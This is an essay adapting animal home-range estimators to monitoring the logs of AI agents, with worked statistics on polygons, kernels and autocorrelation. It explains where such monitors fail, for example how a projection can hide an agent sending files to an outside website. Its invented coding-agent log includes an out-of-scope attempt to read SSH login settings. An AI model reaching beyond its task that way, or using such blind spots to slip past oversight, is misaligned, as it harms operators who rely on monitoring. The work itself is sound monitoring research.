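# Home-range estimation from animal tracking, applied to the logs of AI agents

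## What a home range is, and what could stand for it in an agent's log

A home range is the area an individual animal uses in its ordinary life. Ecologists cannot follow a wild animal everywhere, so they estimate the range from a series of recorded locations, which once came mainly from traps and now often come from radio and satellite collars. They have built many estimators and learned a good deal about how each one goes wrong. An AI agent, which here means an AI model that acts in steps through software tools, together with the program that runs it, leaves a similar record. Its log is a time-stamped list of its actions and their results. An agent's operator would like to know what it normally does and whether it has begun to do more. Ecologists use home-range methods to answer roughly that question about animals. Whether the methods can answer it for agents depends on decisions made before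 any statistics, such as what counts as a location in a log.

### From an area to a distribution

Most ecologists still use the definition that the mammalogist William Henry Burt gave in a 1943 paper, reprinted in *Readings in Mammalogy* (Jones and Anderson, 1970). Burt defined the home range as "that area traversed by the individual in its normal activities", meaning the search for food, mating and the care of young. He excluded "occasional sallies" beyond it, perhaps to explore. An animal could abandon one range and set up another. A migratory species had a summer range and a winter range, and the route between them belonged to neither. Burt also distinguished the range from the territory, which is the part an animal defends. He watched an old female chipmunk drive others off within about fifty yards of her nest, though she sometimes foraged a hundred yards away or more.

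Burt did not say how to measure a home range, but he warned against the obvious method of drawing a line through the outermost captures. Ranges probably have an irregular, amoeba-like outline, so such a line encloses ground the animal may never visit. He considered an area calculated from trapping records only a convenient index of size.

The statistical version came in 1969 from Jennrich and Turner, who, as Alston, Fleming and colleagues (2026) recount in *Clarifying space use concepts in ecology*, coined the term "utilization distribution". This is a probability distribution over places: it gives, for each patch of ground, the chance of finding the animal there. The range then becomes a coverage area, the smallest area $A$ for which

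$$\int_A p(r)\,dr = 0.95,$$

where $p(r)$ is the probability density at location $r$. The 95% is a convention, and Signer and Fieberg (2021), in *A fresh look at an old concept*, note that some ecologists prefer 90%. The discarded 5% stands in, crudely, for Burt's occasional sallies. The choice of estimator matters too. From the same 250 locations of one fisher, a North American relative of the weasel, Signer and Fieberg obtained a 95% range of 4.6 square kilometers by drawing a polygon around the points and 7.3 by estimating a distribution first. Estimators also differ in their target, since some describe where an animal will go in the long run and others where it went while someone was tracking it.

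An animal can only travel so far in ten minutes, so locations recorded close together in time tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation. As a result, a thousand locations may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones, a number known as the effective sample size. An estimator that treats all thousand as independent will tend to underestimate the size of the range.

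### What a log records

A tracking record needs only a place and a time, but an agent's log can hold much more. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of such logs and sorted the possible contents into the inputs and results of each operation, timestamps and costs, the state of the agents taking part, any reasoning the agent wrote out, and the permissions that applied. Few of these are guaranteed in any one log. Some logging tools run inside the agent's own software, while others intercept traffic at a boundary such as a network gateway, so they record different things.

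In the invented extract below, a coding agent has to fix a tax calculation. Each row records one tool call, which is a single action through an interface such as a file reader.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | read file | billing/invoice.py | 212 lines |
| 09:14:05 | read file | billing/tax.py | 88 lines |
| 09:14:31 | run command | run everything in tests/ | 2 failed, 31 passed |
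| 09:21:47 | fetch page | Python manual, decimal numbers | page returned |
| 09:21:58 | edit file | billing/tax.py | 3 lines changed |
| 09:22:20 | run command | run everything in tests/ | 33 passed |
| 09:22:41 | read file | .ssh/config | permission denied |

This looks something like a series of animal locations. The agent works in one folder for a while, goes elsewhere for a page of documentation, and comes back. But the last row has no counterpart in tracking data, because a collar records only where the animal was, while a log also includes places the agent tried and failed to reach. The file in that row holds settings for logging in to other machines. An ecologist who wanted to map only the ground covered would drop the row, but a security team would examine it first.

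The log also leaves out what happened inside the two test runs. A test program can open dozens of files or contact another computer, but this log would show only a single command. Wang and colleagues point out that even a detailed log may lack the evidence an analysis needs. This is a serious problem for range estimation because the log gives no way to tell an unlogged place from an unvisited one.

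### Which individual

Ecologists rarely have to decide what counts as one animal, but "one agent" could mean at least four things: the model, the deployment (a model set up with particular tools and instructions for a particular job), the account whose credentials the agent uses, or a single session.

Some evidence supports treating the model as the individual. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 recorded runs from 21 benchmarks and finds a stable structure in behavior that belongs to the underlying model, after controlling for the task and the harness (the software around the model). But one model may run in thousands of deployments at once, so pooling all their logs is more like mapping the range of a species than the home range of one animal.

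Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue instead that behavior arises when a model is part of a larger system with memory, planning and tools. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine it. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, accordingly locate the model and harness as a unit.

The deployment is probably the best unit for detecting growth in a range, because its tools and purpose stay fairly constant, which makes growth meaningful. However, an operator can swap in a newer model halfway through, which is like moving the collar to a different animal. A session is usually too short. Alston and colleagues describe the effective sample size as roughly the number of times an animal crosses its range during tracking, and an agent may not cross its range even once in a session spent repairing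 one bug. An account merges every agent and person that shares its credentials, which is a problem for studying how one agent behaves but may be just right for studying what someone is doing with those credentials.

### Which space

A location could be a real coordinate if the agent moves through a simulated world, like the 13 agents on an island in *Is this machine playing?* (2026). It could be a coordinate computed from measured features of a run or from an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts or actions close together. Or it could be a category, such as a file or a host (a computer on a network). Categories are the easiest to read off a log, but they have no distances between them. A tax module is not a measurable distance from a page of the Python manual, and an estimator that draws a boundary or smooths over neighboring ground needs distances. Categories can also be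 as fine or as coarse as the analyst chooses. The agent in the extract addressed five places if each file, the test folder and the manual page count separately, four if the two billing files merge into one folder, and two if only the computer matters.

An experiment that the ecologist Roger Powell carried out on himself gives the clearest example of how much such choices matter. He spent the academic year 1990–91 in Laramie, Wyoming, and on 65 randomly chosen days he recorded everywhere he went, nearly always to within ten meters, along with what he ate, earned and spent. *What is a home range?* (Powell and Mitchell, 2012) divides the town into ten-meter squares and maps his use of them in five "currencies": time, energy spent, energy gained, money spent and money earned. No two maps matched. Those for time and energy spent covered everywhere he went, while those for energy gained and money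 spent covered only a few squares, including a grocery store. A reader with only the spending map would learn little about his walk to work. Powell's wife did all the family's grocery shopping during the 65 days, but the researchers credited part of the bill to him because he ate the food. The same bookkeeping problem arises when an agent hands part of its job to another agent.

Agent logs also have several currencies in which a range can be measured. Wang and colleagues list token usage (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes), delay and monetary cost among the things a log can record, and the extract adds lines changed. The range in that extract is a single file when measured in lines changed, but it includes the attempt on the login settings when measured in tool calls. Both maps are valid, and the choice between them depends on what the operator is worried about.

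Powell and Mitchell object to using the time an animal spends in a place as the measure of its importance. Moose can get enough sodium only at a few sites, and the hours a moose spends there are a poor measure of how much it needs them. The usual practice of cutting the outermost 5% of locations causes a related problem. Applied to Powell's own travels, it removes both a trip to the Sierra Madre mountains, which he did not know at all, and a trip to Fort Collins, which he knew well from visits outside the sample. He regarded only Fort Collins as part of his home range, and he could correct the error because the travels were his own. He and Mitchell go on to propose that a home range is the part of an animal's mental map that it keeps up to date, and neither a collar nor a log records that.

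A 95% coverage area leaves out rarely visited places by design. This matters more for agents than for moose, because the action an operator most needs to hear about may be one call in ten thousand. The coverage area can still describe the routine that a rare call departs from, but "inside the 95% area" does not mean "nothing unusual happened".

Computed coordinates have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. In *Agents are not thinking*, the pseudonymous developer technoyoda turns each complete run of an agent into a point by measuring a fixed list of features, then adds up the features' variances to get the width of the resulting cloud. Ten runs of a bug-fixing agent had a width of 5.11 when the features measured effort, such as the number of tool calls and messages. The same runs had a width of zero when the features measured strategy, such as how much of the work stayed on the target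 file. As technoyoda points out, no later metric can reveal a behavior that none of the features captures. For example, an agent could start writing to outside websites without changing a cloud built from message counts.

Having the right feature on the list is not quite enough either. One of technoyoda's longer lists has eight features, including a yes-or-no entry for whether the agent touched a file outside its working directory. That entry is the closest to an operator's worry, but a yes-or-no feature can contribute at most about 0.25 to the total width, which was 5.11 for this list, with 3.81 coming from message count alone. Its variance would also be zero whether no run left the directory or every run did, because width measures spread and not location. Powell and Mitchell make much the same objection to their own field's habit of reporting ranges in hectares, since by "area" Burt meant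 a particular place on the ground and not just its size.

### Seconds or steps

Most home-range estimators are designed for locations recorded at set times, such as once an hour. Powell's diary was event-driven, as agent logs are, with an entry whenever he arrived at or left a place. Powell and Mitchell report that no conventional estimator could use such data directly. They had to convert the diary to a grid and a smoothed map, and lost detail as a result.

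In the extract, the home range depends on whether we measure use by time or by tool calls. Suppose we assign each interval to the place named in the row that starts it. The log covers 519 seconds, 436 of them between the first test run and the next action. By time, the test folder accounts for 88% of use and the billing folder for 10%, so the 95% range includes those two and excludes the manual and the login settings. By tool calls, the billing folder has three of seven, the test folder two, and the manual and the login settings one each. No three places reach 95% of the calls, so the range includes all four. The long gap may have come from a slow test, a slow model or a person who was away before approving the next step, but the log doesn't show which.

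Ecologists handle irregular timing by modeling movement in continuous time and treating the recorded locations as an arbitrary sample from an unbroken path. Alston and colleagues recommend this approach for animals, and it is convincing there because an animal still has a location between recordings. It is much less clear that an agent has one between tool calls. Counting steps avoids this problem, but a harness that splits one edit into three calls then triples the file's weight. A sensible analyst would probably compute the range both ways and look closely at any place that appears in only one version.

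### Studying agents by watching them

The idea of studying machines as ethologists study animals is older than current AI agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to 2019, when a group of computational, behavioral and cognitive scientists described a field they called machine behavior. More recent proposals apply the idea to agents. Zhang and colleagues call for systematic observation, experiments that intervene on behavior, and interpretation guided by theory. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two imaginary negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Both would get the same outcome score, so the evaluator has to observe their actions, change the conditions and observe again. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) calls for tests that vary an agent's role, goals, memory and partners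 to trace a pattern of behavior to one layer of the system. Home-range methods would help only with the observation in these programs, because a larger range is a sign that something changed, but finding out what changed takes an experiment.

Researchers have begun some of this observation. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had no task, and finds patterns specific to each model rather than random exploration. The only external actions these agents could take were observing and communicating, so they had little room to range. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents act in a simulated world, and an AI annotator reads each agent's log, tags events as exploration, foraging, tool use and so on, and then checks the tags against the raw log. The resulting frequencies are close to a utilization distribution over categories, though the paper doesn't use that term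 or draw on what ecologists know about how such estimates fail.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the home-range estimators as a set on agent logs. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa and colleagues gave 100 models coordinates based on the probabilities they assign to actions in a shared set of example runs. For the eight models they checked directly, distance on the map followed the measured difference in behavior in rank order. But each combination of model and harness is a single point on that map, and the method is designed to place an agent without running it. A home range would be the spread of one agent's own actions around such a point.

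*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the other close precedent, uses the estimators but does not apply them to agents. It aims to mark out the conditions under which an AI system may safely operate, and compares a convex hull, which is the same as the ecologists' polygon, with a kernel method that follows the data more closely. In one test on points from a forbidden region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them and the kernel method 4.2%. The hull's error is the kind Burt expected from joining up the outlying points.

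## Fish diets and chatbot answers: minimum convex polygons

The simplest home-range estimator is the outline that Burt warned against. A minimum convex polygon, or convex hull, is the smallest polygon that contains every recorded location and has no inward dents, like a rubber band around pins on a map. In symbols, it is the set of all weighted averages of the locations $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

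This definition doesn't require a map, or even two dimensions, and researchers have drawn hulls around fish diets and chatbot answers. Both resemble an agent's log more than an animal's tracks do, because their points represent something other than places.

Suppose a collar records an animal at the four corners of a square two kilometers on a side, and once at the center. The minimum convex polygon is the square, with an area of 4 square kilometers. If the animal then makes one trip to a point 8 kilometers east of the middle of the eastern edge, the polygon gains a triangle with a base of 2 kilometers and a height of 8, and its area rises to 12 square kilometers. The animal may have crossed the triangle along a single line and never visited the rest of it.

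The usual remedy is the 95% polygon, drawn after discarding the 5% of locations farthest from the average position, as Baíllo and Chacón (2018) describe in *A survey and a new selection criterion for statistical home range estimation*. If the log holds twenty locations, nineteen in the square and one at (10, 1), the distant one is discarded and the area falls back to 4. But if the animal made the trip twice, only one of the two distant locations is discarded and the area stays at 12. Distance from the middle is also a poor guide to what is unusual, as Powell found when trimming cut Fort Collins from his own range. Baíllo and Chacón make this point with 1,455 locations of a Mongolian wolf. The wolf kept mostly to the mountains, but its polygon also included stretches of flat steppe.

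### Why a busier log looks wider

In any direction, the polygon reaches exactly as far as the farthest record. Its size therefore depends on extremes, and the largest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few. Majumdar, Comtet and Randon-Furling (2009), in *Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics*, give the exact average area for independent points. For a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, their result reduces to

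$$\langle A_N\rangle = \pi\sigma^2\big(\langle M_N^2\rangle - 1\big),$$

where $M_N$ is the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. When $N$ is large this grows roughly as $2\pi\sigma^2\ln N$, so it never levels off. The same mathematics gives the average number of corners.

| Records | Average polygon area, in units of σ² | Average number of corners |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
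| 100 | 17 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 14 |

The true 95% area of this cloud is 18.8 in every row. The polygon's area starts below that value, passes it and keeps growing as points are added. In *Theory of Home Range Estimation from Mark-Recapture Measurements of Animal Populations*, Giuggioli, Abramson and colleagues found by simulation that the polygon reaches the true area after about 135 points on average.

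If an agent's workload rises from 100 logged actions a week to 10,000 and its behavior is otherwise unchanged, its range would appear to be two and a half times as large, though autocorrelation slows the growth. That figure is for Gaussian data, where the area grows fairly slowly. If the chance of a trip longer than $r$ falls off only as $r^{-4}$, the area grows as the square root of the number of records, according to the formulas of Majumdar and colleagues, so a log with a hundred times as many records has a polygon ten times as large. The area levels off only when the points have a hard outer limit. An agent in a strict sandbox might have such a limit, but its operator would already know where it is.

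Pooling several copies of an agent has a similar effect. *Convex Hull of N Planar Brownian Motions* (2009) models a herd as independent random walkers and finds that the polygon around all of them grows very slowly with their number. It also finds that, for a fixed number of walkers, the area grows in proportion to the time they have been walking. This is a bigger problem for the method, because the walkers drift ever farther away and so have no home range, yet the method always gives an area.

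### From maps to diets

When ecologists began to measure diets chemically, they applied the polygon to those measurements too. Carbon and nitrogen each come in a lighter and a heavier form, called isotopes. The ratio of heavier to lighter carbon in a fish's muscle closely follows that of its food, so it helps identify the food source. The nitrogen ratio rises by about three to four parts per thousand with each step up the food chain. Ecologists plot each fish as a point, with one ratio on each axis, and use the area of the polygon around a population's points as a measure of how varied its diet is.

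In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Utility of Convex Hull and Standard Ellipse* (2013), Syväranta, Lensu and colleagues tested this measure on 202 perch and 173 roach from a Finnish lake, far more fish than most such studies use. They treated the full collection as the true population, drew 5,000 random samples at each of several sizes from 5 to 80 fish, and computed the area for each sample. They did the same for a newer measure, the standard ellipse, a two-dimensional counterpart of the standard deviation. Its area is $\pi\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the points, and it covers about 39% of a Gaussian cloud.

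| Measure | Area from all the fish | Middle 95% of areas from samples of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon, perch | 31.7 | 3.4 to 18.8 |
| Polygon, roach | 51.1 | 7.8 to 32.6 |
| Ellipse, perch | 3.5 | 1.2 to 6.0 |
| Ellipse, roach | 6.7 | 2.8 to 10.9 |

The median polygon area for 20 perch was 8.6, about a quarter of the full area. Roach have the broader diet, but the ranges of polygon areas for the two species overlap so much that a study with 20 fish of each could easily find the broader diet in perch. The polygon area was still imprecise with sample sizes well above 30.

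The ellipse did better because it is calculated from the covariance of all the fish, while the polygon depends only on the outermost ones. Its median area came close to the full-sample value once a sample had more than about 30 fish. Individual estimates still varied a lot. At those sizes, 95% of them fell within 40 to 50% of the full value, and with ten roach an area of 3.5 was as likely as one of 7.1. An operator who compared two batches of ten agent runs could therefore see the ellipse's area double even though the agent's behavior had not changed. The estimates varied partly because the real isotope values were skewed and sharply peaked. They varied somewhat less when Syväranta and colleagues repeated the test on simulated fish with Gaussian isotope values. Agent logs are probably more like the real fish data, because they contain long routines and rare departures.

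The ellipse's advantage also depends on having many records. In the square example, the single trip to (10, 1) multiplies the ellipse's area by 3.4 and the polygon's by 3. If the animal had visited each of the first five places twenty times, the same trip would enlarge the ellipse by only 40% but would still triple the polygon's area.

Biologists had already drawn conclusions from polygons based on samples of unequal size. Syväranta and colleagues point to a Mexican study in which the native axolotl, a salamander, seemed to have a narrower diet than introduced carp and tilapia. The axolotl also had the smallest sample, and tilapia, which had the widest apparent diet, had the largest. In a study of wolves, with groups of 8, 24 and 46 animals, the areas again increased with sample size. The wolf researchers tried to correct for this by drawing random samples of eight from the larger groups.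 This is the obvious correction for a busy log too, but Syväranta and colleagues don't consider it fully valid, because eight animals may miss most of a population's variety, and reducing the other samples to eight doesn't recover it.

They also object to using the 95% polygon when the points are individuals, because a fish's unusual diet is part of its population's range of diets, and trimming removes that fish. They caution that isotope areas from two lakes are not comparable unless the researcher accounts for differences in the prey. Much the same caution applies to comparing two agent deployments with different tools.

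Diets are easier to handle than text in one respect, though. A fish that eats two foods equally is plotted roughly midway between a fish that eats only the first and a fish that eats only the second, so points inside the polygon correspond to diets a fish could have. Nobody has shown that the point midway between the embeddings of two agent actions corresponds to any action.

### Hulls around a chatbot's answers

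When a language model gives scattered answers to the same question, its uncertainty is probably high. Catak and Kuzlu (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis*, proposed measuring the scatter with polygons. They turned each answer into an embedding with BERT, an older language model, and projected the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A clustering program then grouped nearby answers and set isolated ones aside as noise. They drew a convex polygon around each group and added up the areas to get the uncertainty score. When they raised the temperature of Google's Gemini-Pro, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.25 to 1.0, the average score rose from 0.42 to 7.80 on confusing prompts and from 0.39 to 2.55 on easy ones.

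Some of the rise may come from the method. The clustering program needs a radius within which two answers count as neighbors, and Catak and Kuzlu set that radius equal to the temperature. A larger radius generally takes in more points, which makes the polygons larger even for the same set of answers.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, also object that two dimensions are too few to represent differences in meaning and that summing separate polygons ignores the distance between the groups. A model that answered "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, in nearly the same words each time, could score close to zero.

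Their replacement, Geometric Volume, still uses a hull but keeps more dimensions and builds the hull with archetypal analysis, which finds a small number of extreme points such that every answer is approximately a weighted average of them. The score is the logarithm of the volume of the hull around these points, divided by its number of dimensions. Phillips and colleagues prove that the log-volume is an upper limit on the entropy (an information-theoretic measure of spread) of any distribution inside the hull, and that a distribution reaches the limit only if it is uniform. As with the wolf's steppe, the hull limits how spread out a distribution inside it can be, but the distribution may still be concentrated in one corner.

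Geometric Volume was competitive at detecting false answers but not always the best. A common measure of detection is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 50% is guessing. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, Geometric Volume reached 81.6%, against 77.0% for the best alternative. On trivia questions put to Qwen3 8B, it reached 82.1%, but simply asking the model whether its answer was true reached 86.0%. No measure of spread can detect a false answer that a model gives every time. Similarly, an agent that consistently does one harmful thing has a very small range, so the size of its range would not reveal the harm.

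Later work has added information about the inside of the hull. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) combines a volume with a second term, which reflects how likely two sampled answers are to differ. In the broadest comparison so far, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 measures of spread on datasets whose correct order they knew, each with 10,000 items. The area of the two-dimensional hull came last on both simulated points and sentences from Wikipedia. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly the distances between items are distributed. But Graph Entropy also grows with the number of items, so an operator using it would still have the problem of busy logs. Su and colleagues could compare datasets fairly only because all were the same size.

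### Hundreds of dimensions

Su and colleagues used a two-dimensional hull because computing the volume of a hull in their 384-dimensional embedding space was not feasible. An alarm doesn't need the volume, only a check of whether a new action lies inside the hull of the old ones, which a computer can do quickly in any number of dimensions. But in that many dimensions, a new action nearly always lies outside the hull.

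*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about $N$ points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the old ones goes to one if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to zero if it is below. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. As with the growing polygons, a point is outside the hull if it goes farther than all the others in any single direction, and a space with more dimensions has more such directions.

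Real data behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took 512-dimensional embeddings of photographs from a trained image network, kept a random subset of the dimensions, and checked what share of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. They conclude that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any realistically sized dataset.

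New points can fall outside the hull even when the data have a simple underlying structure. In one of their experiments, all the points lay along a single winding path, so one number was enough to locate each of them, and new points still fell outside. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a winding path can bend through every dimension. An agent whose behavior varies in only one respect could therefore still leave the hull at every step.

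A polygon alarm on raw embeddings would in effect detect new text, so it would sound at nearly every action except word-for-word repeats of earlier ones.

Projecting to two dimensions stops the constant alarms, but it can also hide departures. With a linear projection such as principal component analysis, a point inside the full hull always stays inside the flattened one, but a point outside may end up inside too. The projection can't create a departure, but it is likely to hide the ones that matter most, because it keeps the directions in which the agent varied most in the past. Suppose an agent's earlier actions differ mainly in length and programming language. The first time it sends a file to an outside website, the new action may differ mostly in some third direction and so land among the earlier points after projection.

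Balestriero and colleagues show how misleading the flat picture can be. They used eight popular methods to flatten the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, but the pictures from all eight methods wrongly suggested that many did. If the analyst also refits the projection whenever new records arrive, the axes move, and last month's area is no longer comparable with this month's.

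### What the polygon is still good for

Ecologists have known about most of these faults for decades but still draw polygons. *Mean perimeter and mean area of the convex hull* (2017) describes hulls as a typical way to estimate home ranges and the spread of epidemics. Hulls need no settings, so two analysts with the same records get the same polygon. Giuggioli and colleagues note that methods based on the outermost points give the maximum extent of a range. That is reasonable to measure, as long as nobody mistakes it for the area in regular use.

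For agents, this suggests a modest role for minimum convex polygons in spaces with two or three meaningful axes, such as real coordinates or a couple of measured features. The operator would compare polygons drawn from equal numbers of records and treat a larger one as a reason to look at the log. Every corner of the polygon is a row in that log. In the Gaussian example, the polygon around 10,000 records has about 14 corners, so a person can read each of those rows and see what the agent was doing.

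## 369 tracked animals: kernel utilization distributions

Unlike a polygon, a kernel density estimate uses every record and not just the outermost ones. It places a small hump of probability on each recorded location and adds the humps together, which gives a high density to ground near many records and almost none to ground far from any. With round Gaussian humps, the estimated density at a point $r$ is

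$$\hat p(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2\pi h^2}\exp\left(-\frac{|r-r_i|^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

In this formula $r_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ recorded locations, and $|r-r_i|$ is its distance from the point $r$. The exponential makes each hump highest at its own record and lower farther away. The factor $1/(2\pi h^2)$ scales each hump to a total probability of one, and $1/n$ does the same for their sum. The bandwidth $h$ is the standard deviation of each hump. A small bandwidth produces a spiky map with a peak at every cluster of records, and a large one blurs the peaks into a single mound. According to *Modified home range kernel density estimators that take environmental interactions into account* (Péron, 2019), the choice of bandwidth usually matters more than the exact shape of the humps.

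The analyst finds the 95% coverage area by adding ground, starting where the probability density is highest, until the total probability reaches 95%. Stopping at 50% gives the core range. Neither area has to be convex or in one piece. Suppose eighteen of twenty locations are in the two-kilometer square from the earlier example and two are at the point 8 kilometers to the east. With a bandwidth of half a kilometer, the 95% kernel range is a patch around the square and a separate patch around the distant point, and it excludes the long triangle between them that the polygon included.

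### Choosing the bandwidth

The ideal bandwidth minimizes the expected squared difference between the estimated and true densities, added up over the whole map. The true density is unknown, so the reference rule substitutes a Gaussian with the same spread as the data. For a round cloud of points in two dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each axis, the rule gives a bandwidth close to $h=\sigma n^{-1/6}$.

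Real ranges often have several centers with gaps between them. This makes $\sigma$ large, so the reference rule gives a bandwidth wide enough to fill in the gaps, and the estimated range tends to be too large. For the Mongolian wolf whose polygon included flat steppe, Baíllo and Chacón got a bandwidth of 12.3 kilometers from this rule. A more flexible method gave tilted humps with standard deviations of about 4.9 kilometers in one direction and 3.3 in the other, so each hump covered about a tenth as much ground.

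Least-squares cross-validation doesn't assume a Gaussian shape. The analyst leaves out one record at a time, checks how much density the remaining records give to its location, and picks the bandwidth with the best overall score. *Autocorrelation-informed home range estimation* (Silva, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) reports that ranges drawn this way are typically too small.

*Using Multiscale Spatial Models to Assess Potential Surrogate Habitat*, a study of snakes, points out that the method also works poorly when an animal visits the same spot repeatedly. If a record has an exact duplicate, even a very narrow hump on the duplicate gives the missing spot a high density, so the best-scoring bandwidth can shrink toward zero. Exact duplicates are normal in an agent's log. The short extract from the coding agent had two identical test runs.

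### Ten thousand steps, twenty independent records

Both ways of choosing a bandwidth assume independent records. Suppose an agent logs 10,000 steps over 20 days, each with two meaningful coordinates, and that its position has a correlation time of one day. This means that steps a few minutes apart are nearly always close together, while steps several days apart are almost unrelated. The effective sample size is roughly

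$$N\approx\frac{T}{\tau}=\frac{20\text{ days}}{1\text{ day}}=20,$$

where $T$ is the length of the log and $\tau$ is the correlation time, or for an animal the time it takes to cross its range.

With $n=10{,}000$ the reference rule gives a bandwidth of $0.22\sigma$. With 20 records it gives $0.61\sigma$, which is 2.8 times as wide. The naive analysis therefore spreads each record over only about an eighth of the area it should. The estimated range follows the agent's recorded path too closely, although it shrinks less than eightfold because the humps overlap. Twenty independent records leave wide gaps by chance, and a narrow bandwidth makes those gaps look like places the agent avoids, even though it would probably have filled many of them in another month.

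More detailed logging makes this worse. If the agent's software split each step into ten, the log would hold 100,000 records, but the effective sample size would still be about 20, and the naive bandwidth would shrink by another third. Péron notes that the naive bandwidth approaches zero as the sampling gets finer. So extra records from the same 20 days shrink the kernel range, while the polygon can only grow.

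### A buffalo named Pepper

*Rigorous home range estimation with movement data* (Fleming, Fagan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a kernel method that accounts for autocorrelation. *Guide to autocorrelated home range estimation* (Silva, Fleming and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the method with 1,725 locations of an African buffalo nicknamed Pepper.

They begin with a variogram, a plot of how far apart two locations tend to be as the time between them grows. For each time lag $\Delta$, the analyst takes all pairs of locations that far apart in time and computes half their average squared distance:

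$$\hat\gamma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{2m}\sum |r(t+\Delta)-r(t)|^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs. If an animal keeps returning to the same area, the curve rises and then levels off, because beyond a certain lag more time takes it no farther away. Pepper's leveled off after about a month.

This plateau is the check for range residency. Bayisa, Seals and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modelling Home Range and Intraspecific Spatial Interaction in Wild Animal Populations* that the plateau's height is proportional to the size of the range, and that data without a plateau may be unsuitable for home-range analysis. A plain kernel doesn't include this check, so like a polygon it gives an area even for an animal that is leaving permanently. The check requires some judgment. In *Home Range and Habitat Selection of the Endangered Red Goshawk*, a few birds had no clear plateau, and the researchers decided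 those cases one by one.

Next, the analyst fits several movement models and keeps the one that best balances accuracy against complexity. The simplest treats all locations as independent. Another, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, combines random movement with a pull toward a center, so the correlation between two positions decays with the time $\Delta$ between them as $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. A third, which fitted Pepper best, adds persistence in speed and direction. Speed and direction mean little for an agent that jumps from a folder to a web page, so its log would probably support the second model at most.

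The calculation still finds the bandwidth that minimizes the expected squared error, but it now uses the fitted model to account for correlations between records. Pepper's 1,725 locations had an effective sample size of only 15.7, so the bandwidth was much wider than the naive one.

The wider bandwidth is still based on the Gaussian reference rule, which tends to oversmooth, so the software also pulls the contours inward by a calculated amount. In simulations by Silva and colleagues, the method with this correction did better than a plain kernel at every sample size, but without it did worse once the effective sample size passed about 32. These simulations somewhat favored the method because the simulated animals followed one of the models it fits.

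Pepper's collar switched partway through from recording one location an hour to one every two hours. Optional weights correct for this by counting records from thinly sampled periods more heavily. For Pepper, they changed the estimated area only from 757 to 761 square kilometers. Weighting isn't always enough, though. *Local resource availability drives habitat use by a threatened avian granivore* combined frequent automatic locations with sparse manual ones and found that the automatic ones still dominated the weighted estimate, so it kept only two automatic records a day.

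For an agent's log, using these weights amounts to measuring the range by time and not by tool calls.

The method also gives a confidence interval, which for Pepper's unweighted estimate was 430 to 1,175 square kilometers. If two agent logs each had this much uncertainty and one estimated range were twice the other, the difference would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For a Mongolian gazelle in the same guide, with 49 locations and an effective sample size of 4.5, the estimated range was 13,274 square kilometers, with an interval of 3,231 to 30,280.

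### Testing the estimators on 369 animals

Noonan, Tucker and colleagues (2019) published the largest comparison of these estimators at the time, *An analysis of autocorrelation and bias in home range estimation*, using satellite locations of 369 animals from 27 species on five continents. They tested kernels with bandwidths chosen by the autocorrelated method, least-squares cross-validation and two rules of thumb. They also tested the minimum convex polygon and local convex hulls, which join many small hulls drawn around neighboring records.

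Nobody knows the true range of a wild animal, so the study scored the estimates with half-sample cross-validation. The analyst cuts each animal's track in half in time, estimates a 95% range from the first half, and counts what share of the second half's locations fall inside it. If the estimator is accurate, the share should be about 95% for a typical animal. The cut has to be in time because, if the analyst split the records at random, nearly every location in the test half would have a close neighbor in the other half, and even a range that was far too narrow would pass.

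The autocorrelated method's 95% ranges contained a median of 95.3% of the later locations, and its 50% ranges contained 50.1%. Its 95% areas were on average twice as large as those from the conventional methods, which underestimated the area more as the effective sample size fell. Silva and colleagues give the average underestimate in these conditions as a factor of about 2 to 13, depending on the method. Polygons were also too small, even though they grow without limit given enough independent records.

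Small effective samples were common even in long tracks. About 72% of the animals had more than 1,000 recorded locations, but only 4% had an effective sample size above 1,000, and 30% had one below 30.

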